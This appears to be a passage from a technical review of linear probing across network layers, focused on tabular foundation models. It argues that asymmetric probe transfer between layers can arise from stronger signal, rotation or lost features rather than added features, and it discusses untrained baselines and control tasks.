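#### Predictions for deeper networks

The model's prediction is stricter when there are more layers and each adds one feature of equal strength. The table shows the AUC for four layers, again with unit noise in every coordinate that does not yet hold its feature.

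| Trained on | Tested on layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Layer 2 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Layer 3 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Layer 4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Each row is flat from the diagonal onwards, because later layers preserve the features that the probe uses. If early probes instead lose accuracy on later layers, some features have changed form or weakened, even if late probes score lower still on early layers. A flat row is therefore stronger evidence of preservation than an early-to-late advantage. Probes' scores on their own layers should also rise at every layer, and for every pair of layers, the earlier probe should do better on the later layer than the later probe does on the earlier one.

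The results for TabPFN v1 do not fit that last prediction. If the asymmetry is noticeable only in its early layers, the later ones probably add few features that a linear probe can read. This counts against Balef and colleagues' claim that "each layer cumulatively enriches the representation". TabICL fits the added-features account better. Balef and colleagues think that its initial compression of each row already produces strong features. The main layers would then have less to add, which would explain why the asymmetry was weak.

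In TabPFN v2, where the asymmetry was strongest, Küken and colleagues found that decoding from layers after the fifth barely improved AUC. Their decoders are nonlinear, so later layers may still make features easier for a linear probe to read. But an asymmetry between two of those later layers would be weak evidence that the second contains class information the first lacks.

Cannistraci and Vogt report in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* that a linear map can replace up to about 94% of the blocks in a tabular foundation model without harming its predictions. If the map works on each row separately, a linear probe cannot read any class after the map that it could not read before, as with the linear layers discussed earlier. At least in the most favourable cases, most blocks would then add no linearly readable feature that the final prediction needs.

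## Causes of asymmetric probe transfer other than added features

Brain-imaging researchers observed asymmetric transfer long before anyone measured it in tabular models. To find out whether the brain represents something the same way in two situations, they train a classifier on brain activity from one and test it on activity from the other. In 2009, Eger and colleagues found that a classifier trained to distinguish numbers shown as digits also worked for numbers shown as groups of dots, but not the reverse. They took this to support a model in which the neurons that respond to digits are a subset of those that respond to dots. Balef and colleagues similarly infer that later layers keep the features of earlier ones and add new ones.

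### Identical patterns with unequal noise

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, tested this inference on simulated brain scans, where they knew the right answer. The simulated region had 900 voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, and 392 of them distinguished between two conditions. Half of these responded with a strength of 1 to the first condition and 0.5 to the second, and the other half did the opposite. Each dataset had 16 trials per condition.

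In the simplest simulation, two datasets shared the same pattern and differed only in their signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the average signal across the region divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Transfer worked equally well in both directions when the ratios were equal, but when they differed substantially, training on the noisier data and testing on the cleaner data gave higher accuracy than the reverse. With a ratio of about 0.05 in one dataset and more than 0.4 in the other, the difference in accuracy exceeded 10 percentage points. Two common linear classifiers gave the same result.

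Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck then made the informative voxels of one dataset a subset of those in the other. Training on the dataset with fewer informative voxels and testing on the other worked better than the reverse. When it had a fifth as many informative voxels, this happened even with equal noise in the two datasets. Nested features and unequal noise can therefore each produce the asymmetry, so Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck conclude that researchers can infer nesting only after showing that the two datasets are about equally noisy.

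The layers of a tabular model probably fail that condition. Balef and colleagues found that the separation gap generally increases with depth. The gap can grow without the class signal becoming cleaner, but the scale-independent measures described earlier also tended to rise, so the signal is probably cleaner in later layers.

### Why a stronger signal is enough

The effect is easy to calculate for a simple probe whose weights are the average training row of one class minus the average training row of the other. If both layers have p coordinates, each having independent noise with standard deviation 1 within each class, then the distance d between a layer's class means is its signal-to-noise ratio.

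1. With N training rows, half from each class, each class average has an error variance of 2/N in every coordinate. The difference between the averages has an error variance of 4/N.
2. Over p coordinates, the errors add up to a vector with a squared length of about 4p/N, nearly perpendicular to the true difference between the classes.
3. The probe's direction therefore deviates from the true class direction by an angle θ, where cos θ = d_train / √(d_train² + 4p/N).
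4. If the classes differ in the same direction at the test layer, the probe's scores there have a signal-to-noise ratio of d_test cos θ, which gives:

AUC = Φ(d_test cos θ / √2)

Now let d be 1 at an early layer and 3 at a late one. The late layer contains no new feature, only the same class difference with less noise. The table uses the 192 coordinates of TabPFN v2 and three realistic numbers of training rows, from about 14 for the smallest dataset in Balef and colleagues' study to about 3,333 for the largest.

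| Rows used to train the probe | Early-to-late | Late-to-early | Native, early layer | Native, late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 3,333 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Early-to-late transfer works better in every row. The late probe always has the more accurate direction, because it learned from clearer examples, but noise in the early layer limits its score there. More training data makes the asymmetry larger, because it improves the early probe's direction, which was that probe's main disadvantage.

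The same reasoning reproduces the brain-imaging result fairly well. For accuracy with a cutoff midway between the classes, the √2 in the formula becomes 2. With 900 voxels and 32 trials, signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05 and 0.4 in the two datasets give accuracies of about 80% and 72% for the two directions. Raising the higher ratio to 0.5 gives 86% and 73%. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck suggest that a classifier trained on clean data can place its boundary in many positions, some of which fail on noisier data. This may contribute to the gap, but the formula gives a gap of the right size without it.

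The formula also covers layers whose class directions differ. If the directions are at an angle φ to each other, the signal-to-noise ratios of the transferred scores are:

early-to-late: d_early × d_late × cos φ / √(d_early² + 4p/N)

late-to-early: d_early × d_late × cos φ / √(d_late² + 4p/N)

The numerators are identical, so as long as cos φ is positive, early-to-late transfer works better whenever d_late is larger than d_early, whether the late layer has strengthened an old feature, added a new one or dropped one. This also explains van den Hurk and Op de Beeck's result with nested datasets. The two datasets had equal noise, but the one with more informative voxels had a larger total difference between the conditions.

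Under these assumptions, the asymmetry adds no information beyond a good measure of separation. A class signal that grows relative to the noise could produce both the rising separation gap and the asymmetric transfer, which Balef and colleagues treat as two pieces of evidence. The assumptions matter because real layers have unequal and correlated noise. When the noise differs between coordinates, an added feature need not produce an asymmetry, as in the earlier example of a late probe tested on an empty, constant coordinate.

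A strengthening signal would count against Balef and colleagues' claim that each layer adds features, but not against iterative inference. Greff and colleagues describe a network that estimates one quantity more accurately at each layer, in the same coordinates throughout. So the asymmetry could be compatible with the hypothesis even if the argument from added features is wrong.

### Comparing a transferred probe with a native one

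Testing a late-layer probe and a native probe on the same early layer can distinguish the two explanations, because both probes then face the same noise. If the late layer only has a stronger signal, the late probe should do at least as well as the native one. With 200 training rows, it scores 0.72 against the native probe's 0.63, and with unlimited rows both score 0.76. If the late probe relies on an added feature that is still noise at the early layer, it should do worse. In the earlier example with one added feature, it scored 0.69 against the native probe's 0.76.

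Therefore, if a late probe scores below the native one, a stronger signal cannot be the only change. But the late layer has not necessarily added a feature, as the following examples with unlimited training rows show.

| Change from early to late layer | Native, early | Native, late | Early-to-late | Late-to-early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class signal triples in the same direction | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
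| Class direction rotates by 45° | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Class direction rotates by 45° and the signal triples | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| One of two equal features disappears and the other triples | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

A rotation alone lowers both transfer scores equally. Both fall to 0.5 at 90°, and beyond that the probes rank the classes in the wrong order. But a rotation combined with a stronger signal produces the same pattern as an added feature, in which the early probe does well on the late layer but the late probe scores lower on the early layer than the probe trained there.

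A representation can rotate without changing the information it contains. Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that, under mild technical conditions, two models that give the same output scores for every input can still have final representations that differ by an affine map (multiplication by an invertible matrix plus a fixed shift). A probe then needs a corresponding adjustment to give the same scores in both models. Their theorem compares the final layers of different models, but the same applies to two layers of one network. Residual connections make layers more likely to share coordinates but do not guarantee it.

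The last row of the table fits Balef and colleagues' interpretation least well, because the late layer loses a feature and adds none. The early probe still improves from 0.84 to 0.93 when applied to the late layer, because the remaining feature has become so strong. The late probe scores 0.76 on the early layer, below the early probe's 0.84, because it doesn't use the feature that the late layer has lost. The network therefore shows all the signs of cumulative enrichment even though it has discarded information.

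Above-chance transfer from early to late layers is not enough to establish that the representation stays the same. In *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023) scanned people's primary visual cortex, where neurons respond to particular combinations of position and orientation. A classifier trained to recognise a striped pattern's position at one orientation also worked at others, which wrongly suggested that the code for position did not depend on orientation.

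Soto and Narasiwodeyar recommend also testing whether performance drops between the training and test contexts. If transfer is above chance, the lack of a significant drop favours a stable representation, but a drop is inconclusive. Between layers, even the lack of a drop can mislead if the signal grows stronger, as in the example with the lost feature.

A more direct check is to train a probe on both layers' coordinates together. If this joint probe does better than the late layer's native probe, the early layer holds something that a linear probe can no longer read from the late one. If it does better than the early layer's native probe, the late layer has made something newly readable. The joint probe has twice as many weights, so it needs many training examples or careful regularisation to discourage large weights.

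#### How many rows the comparison needs

Comparison with a native probe can also fail to reveal an added feature. Suppose that the early layer has one feature with a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, and that the late layer has the same feature with a ratio of 2 and a new feature, also with a ratio of 2. With unlimited training rows, the late probe scores 0.69 on the early layer, below the native probe's 0.76, as expected. With 200 rows, the late probe scores 0.66 and the native probe 0.63, because the late probe gains more from its cleaner training data than it loses by putting weight on the missing feature.

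For 192 coordinates, the order reverses at about 576 training rows. Only nine of the 49 tables, all in TabArena, provide that many rows for the probe. An average over all the tables could therefore hide added features, and the larger tables would be more informative. The exact threshold depends on the probe and the strengths of the features, but the problem is general. A late probe that scores below the native one is informative at any table size, but a higher score means little on a small table.

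#### Whether the published matrices allow the comparison

Balef and colleagues' matrices contain the two scores needed, the late probe's score on the early layer and the early layer's native score. But they show normalised AUC as colours, and whether the order of the two scores is preserved depends on how the AUC was normalised. Rescaling a whole matrix at once, or each test layer separately, preserves the order because both scores come from the same test layer. Rescaling each training layer separately can change it, as can averaging over tables that were rescaled by different amounts.

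Readers might still see a large difference in the colours, but they could not tell whether it held on the larger tables. Balef and colleagues base their conclusion on the difference between the two directions of transfer, which a stronger signal also explains. They have released their code, so other researchers could make the comparison for each table using unnormalised scores.

### A benchmark for identical representations

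Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, account for unequal signal strength by calculating how well a pattern should transfer if two representations are identical. They treat representations as identical if the classes differ in the same direction in both, even if by different amounts.

Their method replaces classification accuracy with a distance measure, such as the cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. To compute it, a researcher estimates the vector between the class means separately from two parts of the data, adjusts both estimates for the noise, and takes their dot product. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so they cancel out on average. Within one layer, the result is about d². Between two layers, it is d_early × d_late × cos φ, and the order of the layers makes no difference.

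If the representations are identical, cos φ is 1 and the expected value between layers is the geometric mean of the two values within layers:

expected value = √(D_early × D_late)

For signal-to-noise ratios of 1 and 3, the values within layers are 1 and 9, so the expected value is 3. Researchers have often used the smaller of the two within-layer values, here 1, as the reference. An observed value of 2 would be well above that reference, although it is only two thirds of what identical representations would give. For the example with one added feature, the values within layers are 1 and 2, the expected value is 1.41 and the actual value is 1. The benchmark therefore distinguishes an added feature from a stronger signal, but a rotation would also produce a shortfall.

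The benchmark does not work for accuracy or AUC, because neither grows in proportion to the distance between classes. Accuracy, for instance, cannot exceed 100% however far apart the classes are. In the example with 200 training rows, the native AUCs are 0.63 and 0.96, and their geometric mean is 0.78. The transfer AUCs are 0.83 one way and 0.72 the other, even though the class directions are identical. Someone who used 0.78 as the benchmark would wrongly conclude from the 0.72 that the representations differ.

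Sandhaeger and Siegel write that asymmetries in cross-classification "simply reflect differences in signal to noise ratio", citing van den Hurk and Op de Beeck. The simulations don't fully support this, because nested features also produced an asymmetry when noise was equal. The claim is more accurate if the signal-to-noise ratio includes the total difference between the classes, not just the noise in each voxel.

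Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023) applied the benchmark in *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*. Participants judged whether a cloud of dots contained downward motion, and learned which button stood for which answer either before or after seeing the dots. The researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and compared how the brain represented the choice in the two conditions. Transfer between conditions was never significantly below the value expected for identical representations. The researchers call the representations indistinguishable, but acknowledge that their measurements could miss differences between the underlying circuits.

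In general, a value significantly below the benchmark shows that two representations differ, but a value close to it does not prove that they are identical. When the signal is very weak, the benchmark also tends to be too low, which makes differences harder to detect.

Applying the method to tabular models would require the same noise adjustment for both layers, because otherwise the dot product has no clear meaning. Sandhaeger and colleagues estimated the noise from a period before each trial began. A network has no such period, so a researcher would have to pool the within-class variation across the two layers or choose another standard.

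The benchmark also has to be calculated for each table before averaging. Suppose two layers have identical representations on two tables, and their within-layer values are 1 and 9 on one table and 9 and 1 on the other. The between-layer value is 3 on both tables, which matches the benchmark. Averaging the within-layer values first gives 5 for each layer and a benchmark of 5, so the representations would wrongly appear to differ.

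### Shifts and rescalings

Layers can also differ in their average position or overall scale. A linear probe compares a weighted total of the coordinates with a cutoff. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the totals by the same amount, and multiplying every row by the same positive number rescales them. Either change can alter accuracy but not AUC, because the totals stay in the same order.

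Suppose a probe's totals average 4 in one class and 2 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 and a cutoff of 3.

| | Original layer | All totals rise by 3 | All totals triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 4 and 2 | 7 and 5 | 12 and 6 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy with a cutoff of 3 | 84% | 51% | 58% |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Balef and colleagues use AUC for their main results, so a uniform shift or rescaling cannot explain the asymmetry they found with logistic regression. It could explain an asymmetry in their multiclass results, which use balanced accuracy. It could also affect the AUC of a k-nearest-neighbours probe, because a shift changes which training rows are closest to a test row. The nearest-neighbours probe could therefore show an asymmetry for reasons that do not affect logistic regression, which makes the agreement between the probes less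 informative than it appears.

Some changes of scale can affect AUC. If a layer stretches some coordinates more than others, or rescales each row by a different factor, the order of the rows can change.

### Transfer between layers of language models

The language model Pythia 12B has an asymmetry that seems to follow a change of this kind. Belrose and colleagues trained a translator for each of its layers. A translator multiplies the layer's representation by a matrix, which corrects for changes in coordinates between layers, and adds a fixed vector to correct for shifts. The model's own output step can then turn the result into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. The researchers applied each translator to every other layer and measured the transfer penalty, which is the translator's cross-entropy loss on the new layer minus its loss on the layer it was trained on. Cross-entropy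 is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.

Transfer penalties tended to be larger between layers whose coordinates varied in less similar patterns (the rank correlation between penalty and similarity was −0.78). This similarity is the same in both directions, so it does not explain why penalties were higher for translators trained on layers with two outlier dimensions (layer 5 and later) and tested on layers without them than for the reverse.

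Part of this asymmetry may come from how the penalty is defined. It subtracts the translator's loss on its own layer, which is lower for late translators because later layers give better predictions. Suppose the best possible loss is 4 at an early layer and 2 at a late one. The late translator then has a penalty of at least 2 on the early layer, even if both layers use the same coordinates, while the early translator could have a negative penalty on the late layer. Subtracting the loss of the test layer's own translator instead would remove this effect. But the effect does not obviously explain why the asymmetry would follow the outlier dimensions, since predictions improve gradually across many layers.

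Outlier dimensions could plausibly cause such a pattern. If a coordinate is about 50 for every input at a late layer, a translator with a weight of 0.2 on it adds 10 to some output score, and its fixed vector can subtract that 10. At an early layer where the coordinate is near 0, only the subtraction remains, so the score is 10 too low. Cross-entropy penalises that error heavily. In a binary task, a linear probe's AUC would not change, because every row's score would fall by the same amount.

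An outlier dimension that varies between rows could affect AUC, but it would tend to harm the early probe. Logistic regression trained on a late layer can learn to give a noisy outlier little weight. A probe trained on a layer before the outlier appears can't learn this, so even a small accidental weight on that dimension could add a lot of noise to its scores on the late layer. Outlier dimensions may therefore well explain the asymmetry in Pythia's cross-entropy, but they are unlikely to explain the early-to-late advantage in the AUC of tabular models.

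#### Blocks of layers that share a direction

In the language model Gemma-3-27B, early and late layers differ too much for probes to transfer well in either direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* had the model choose which of two tasks to carry out, over many pairs, and used the choices to give each task a preference score. Linear probes then predicted these scores from the representations at 20 layers. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was about 0.6 at layer 2 and reached 0.825 at layer 32.

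From about layer 26 onwards, a probe trained on one layer worked nearly as well on the other layers in this range as on its own. Their weight vectors also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 across these layers and at least 0.8 between neighbouring ones. The weight vectors from layers 2 to 17 were nearly perpendicular to those from the late layers.

Correlation, like AUC, ignores uniform shifts and rescalings, so these cannot explain the poor transfer between the two groups. A stronger signal in the same direction cannot explain it either, because the early probes would then have done well on the late layers. The result also doesn't fit an account in which later layers only add features and leave the old ones readable. The early layers do contain information about the model's preferences, but the directions that encode it there no longer predict those preferences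 in the late layers.

The class direction may have rotated, or the early and late probes may pick up different information. For example, an early probe could predict preferences from a task's topic, while a late one uses something closer to the model's evaluation of the task. At layer 32, new probes trained after the main preference direction was removed still predicted preferences for familiar topics but did much worse on new ones, so a probe can succeed by relying on topic.

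Tabular models may have a similar structure. When Balef and colleagues compared the representations of different layers directly, they found blocks of similar layers in every model except TabPFN v1 and TabICL. In their earlier workshop paper, the transfer asymmetry was strongest in TabPFN v2, which has such blocks, and weaker in the two models without them. Three models are too few to establish a connection, but the asymmetry might arise mainly at the boundaries between blocks. Comparing transfer within blocks with transfer between them would test this and show whether "each layer" contributes to the asymmetry or only a few do.

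## Untrained baselines, and networks in which separation stalls or reverses

A rising separation curve alone does not show that a network learned to separate classes. The classes may already be partly separated in the input, and an architecture can change distances whatever its weights are. An untrained copy of the network, with its initial random weights, provides a baseline. If the gap rises from 0.1 to 0.3 across the untrained copy and from 0.1 to 0.5 across the trained one, training accounts for half of the rise. The baseline need not be flat; He and Su found that their D may increase with depth before training.

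### What random layers do to angles

Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, worked out how a random layer changes the angle between two inputs. The layer multiplies each input by a matrix of numbers drawn from a bell curve, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. If the inputs are at an angle θ (in radians) and the layer is wide enough, the angle θ′ between the outputs very probably comes close to:

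cos θ′ = cos θ + ψ(θ), where ψ(θ) = (sin θ − θ cos θ) / π

The term ψ is almost 0 for small angles and rises to 1 at 180°, so small angles barely change and large ones shrink a lot.

The same term appears in the formula for distances. With the paper's scaling of the weights, two inputs of length 1 satisfy approximately:

squared distance after = ½ × squared distance before − ψ(θ)

The original paper added ψ instead of subtracting it. It concluded that distances shrink most between inputs at small angles, which would mean that even random layers favour class separation. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) disputed the result. In *Correction* (2020), Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein agreed that one formula was wrong but maintained that the error affects only one claim.

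Two opposite inputs show why ψ must be subtracted. Their squared distance is 4. After the ReLU, each coordinate is nonzero in only one of the two outputs, so the outputs are perpendicular, and their squared distance is 1. Subtracting ψ from half the squared input distance gives the correct value, 2 − 1 = 1, while adding it gives 3.

| Angle before the layer | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
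| Angle after the layer | 28° | 52° | 71° | 84° | 90° |
| Squared distance after, as a share of before | 44% | 39% | 34% | 30% | 25% |

If inputs from the same class are always 30° apart and inputs from different classes are always 60° apart, applying the formula repeatedly gives the cosine gap in an untrained network of this kind.

| Number of random layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
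| Cosine distance within classes | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Cosine distance between classes | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Gap | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Within-class divided by between-class distance | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The classes look less separated after every layer, by both the gap and the ratio. The layers need not lose much information, though. Giryes and colleagues also proved that an algorithm can approximately recover a layer's input from its output if the layer is wide enough. In such a network, a rising cosine gap cannot be due to random layers. Training has to counteract their effect even to keep the curve flat, so a flat curve would also reflect some learning.

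The Euclidean gap is less predictable because it depends on the scale of the weights. In the same example, the gap in squared distances falls from 0.73 to 0.27 at the first layer. Doubling the weights would make it rise to 1.09 instead, without changing the angles.

The weights of a random layer don't depend on class labels. If an image is at the same angle to an image of its own class as to an image of another class, the layer changes both distances by the same amount. Any class separation in an untrained network therefore comes from the input.

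Angles between images can also shrink in trained networks. Giryes and colleagues compared pairs of images in a trained 19-layer ImageNet classifier. The formula predicts that angles below 45° shrink to about 95% of their size at each layer, or to 44% after 16 layers, and the measured angles were close to that. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so nearly all random pairs come from different classes. Images of different classes therefore moved closer together in angle, and the classes could become better separated only if images of the same class moved even closer together.

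The theory does not cover tabular transformers, which have attention and residual connections. Untrained attention probably gives similar weight to every row, so it would add nearly the same vector to each, and a shared offset like this usually lowers the cosine gap. Measuring untrained copies of the six models would be more reliable than this argument.

### Separation before and after training

Waagen, Rainey and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models*, compared networks before and after training, using the Henze–Penrose statistic. They computed it for each pair of classes at each layer:

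1. Pool the representations of the two classes and join all the points into a tree with the shortest possible total length.
2. Count the links S that join points of different classes.
3. With n points in one class and m in the other, calculate H = 1 − S(n + m)/(2nm).

With 1,000 images per class, the tree has 1,999 links. If the classes are fully mixed, about 1,000 links cross between them and H is about 0. If only 100 cross, H is 0.9. The tree depends only on which distances are shorter than others, so rescaling all the distances doesn't change H. But H stops rising once the classes are separated, even if each class then becomes more tightly clustered.

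Waagen and colleagues trained five networks on MNIST, five on CIFAR-10 and five on CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels. Each network had four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so each layer had 45 values of H. The researchers compared layers with a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the values between two layers and counts how often shuffling produces a difference in means as large as the observed one.

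In the raw pixels, H was between 0.9 and 1 for all pairs of MNIST digits, between about 0.05 and 0.8 for CIFAR-10, and near 0 with random labels. Before training, only the last layer, which maps 512 coordinates to 10, changed the average H significantly. It significantly reduced separation in 12 of the 15 networks.

The table shows the average change in H at the later steps of the CIFAR-10 networks, across the five networks of each kind. "New images" are images held back from training.

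| Step | True labels, untrained | True labels, training images | True labels, new images | Random labels, training images | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU of the fourth convolutional layer | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Pooling after that layer | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| First fully connected layer with its ReLU | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
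| Last fully connected layer | −0.20 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

On the training images with true labels, only the last fully connected layer improved separation significantly in all five networks. The pooling step did so in four. Pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch of the image, and it raised H by 0.05 before training, so the architecture may account for nearly half of pooling's effect. Separation fell in all five networks at the ReLU just before pooling.

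The eight steps before that ReLU raised H by 0.16 in total, although only one of the 40 individual changes was significant. The test easily misses small improvements because the 45 class pairs differ so much from one another, so a step without a significant change may still have improved separation. The third and fourth convolutional layers separated the classes significantly better than when untrained in all five networks, but the first showed no significant improvement on any dataset.

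With random labels, each class is an arbitrary mixture of cats, ships and other images. Separation still rose from about 0 to about 1 on the training images, almost entirely in the two fully connected layers, but stayed near 0 on new images. A steep rise in separation can therefore come from memorisation alone. The networks trained on true labels also did some memorising. Their gain in separation at the pooling step was the same on training and new images, but the gain at the last layer was 0.21 on training images and 0.08 on new ones.

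In tabular models, known labels could likewise inflate the gap between support rows, but not the gap between query rows.

### What a probe can learn by itself

Probes need baselines too, because a flexible probe can learn a task even if the network's representations are not organised for it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed testing for this by comparing a real task with a control task. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary got a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

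They applied probes to ELMo, an early language model with two main layers.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The larger network gains only 0.1 percentage points over the linear probe on the real task but memorises random tags far better, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layer 1 gives slightly better accuracy but lower selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its accuracy may be higher because individual words are easier to recognise there. A small rise or fall in probe accuracy across depth can have the same cause.

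Control tasks are still a standard check, recommended in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, since a probe cannot memorise tags for words it cannot tell apart. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after one of its probes scored 74.5% on a control task. Selectivity would rank that probe as the worst, contrary to the paper's other tests. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the representations instead. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule gets a worse score, even if its final accuracy is high.

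The control also works differently when test examples do not repeat training examples. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences and trained control probes at every layer. When the task was to track whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This rules out some shortcuts, such as guessing from a symbol's position. It is less informative about the probe's capacity, because memorising random labels does not help with new sequences.

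Probes of tabular models are also tested on new rows, so a control with random labels would give an AUC near 0.5 however flexible the probe was. A more useful baseline is the same probe trained on the original columns or on the activations of an untrained copy of the model, which would show how much of the score the probe could achieve without the trained layers.

### Clusters that form abruptly

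Even separation that clearly comes from training can appear late in the network. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) followed 90,000 ImageNet photographs from 300 classes through ResNet152, a trained 152-layer residual network. At each layer, they measured the share of each image's 30 nearest neighbours that belonged to its class. The average share was 0.10 at layer 142 and rose to 0.72 over the last ten layers. Five other image networks, with and without residual connections, showed the same late rise.

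The representation also changed gradually before the jump. From layer 10 to layer 142, adjacent layers shared about 95% of each image's neighbours, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of them. Doimo and colleagues also looked for density peaks, regions where many images lie close together. The input had two large peaks, roughly for light and dark images, which disappeared by layer 34. By layer 97 two new ones had formed, mostly for animals and for artefacts. These still held 97% of the images at layer 142, and then they broke up into individual classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports 229 peaks at the end of this process. Excluding ten small peaks, the most common class made up an average of 89.9% of the images in each peak.

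So the timing of separation depends on which classes a researcher measures. A curve for animals against artefacts would start to rise around layer 97, while one for dog breeds would stay flat for another 45 layers. The network seems to separate broad groups first and then divide them, a form of progressive separation that a curve for the final classes does not show.

The measure also makes the jump look sharper than it is. Each image is compared with 299 others from its own class and 89,700 from other classes, but only the closest 30 count. Suppose the distances in each group follow a bell curve, with the same spread but a lower average for the image's own class.

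| Difference between the averages, in standard deviations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 30 nearest neighbours from the same class | 0.3% | 8% | 54% | 97% |

Equal steps in the distances produce a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, but this explains only part of the jump. Under the same assumptions, a share of 0.10 corresponds to a difference of 1.1 standard deviations and a share of 0.72 to 2.3, so the last ten layers would still have added slightly more than the first 142. Doimo and colleagues found that linear CKA with the output layer rose steadily from the early layers, so the broad arrangement of the images develops gradually, while the close neighbourhoods change late.

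The share rose abruptly only on ImageNet. When the researchers trained the same architecture on MNIST, the share was already 0.78 in the pixels and reached 1 by layer 34. On CIFAR-10 it rose more smoothly. They attribute the difference to the complexity of ImageNet's classes. Their ImageNet measurements used the training images, so some of the late clustering may also be memorisation, as in the last layer of Waagen and colleagues' networks.

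### Classes and inputs the network was not trained for

The last layers of a network can make classes harder to distinguish if the network never learned to separate them. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using a two-layer network that takes a single training step. Training mainly strengthens the direction β that distinguishes the training classes. A new class with mean μ forms a tight cluster if its component along β, measured by βᵀμ, is large in magnitude. Two such classes separate well if their components have opposite signs, but merge if the signs are the same.

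For example, a network trained to distinguish cats from trucks would probably place foxes on the cat side and buses on the truck side, so it would separate foxes from buses well. Foxes and wolves would both fall on the cat side, and more training could push them together. Real networks have more layers and take many steps, but the same mechanism could explain why the image classifiers described earlier distinguish unfamiliar classes less well in their late layers.

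*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested text embeddings from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The models included transformers and Mamba, which has no attention, so the pattern does not depend on one architecture.

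Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised for the pretraining task. Training a model to predict the next word does not require the topic of a text to stay easy to read at the output. The model's next-word prediction could improve at every layer while topics become harder to separate. These results are therefore evidence against cumulative enrichment as a general rule for any class a researcher might choose, but not against iterative inference.

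In vision transformers, the benefit of reading an earlier layer depends on the new task. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) probed 15 models on 18 image datasets and compared each model's final output with the best position anywhere inside it. In one version of DINOv2, reading from the best position raised accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.6% to 68.0% on Quickdraw, a collection of simple sketches. Across datasets, the gain rose with the difficulty of transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

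Part of that correlation follows from how Odonnat and colleagues defined difficulty. They used the average error at the final output, and a probe that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point. Their experiment with damaged images is more convincing evidence about depth. They trained probes on normal CIFAR-10 images and tested them on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered versions. As the damage became more severe, the best layer moved earlier.

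In 64.8% of cases, the best position was inside a layer's feedforward part, straight after the activation function, and the last layer was the most common location. These internal vectors usually have more coordinates than the running total, which gives a linear probe more features to use. Choosing only the best layer of the running total recovered 31.9% of the possible gain. Comparing the final output with the best position anywhere therefore overstates how much earlier layers help.

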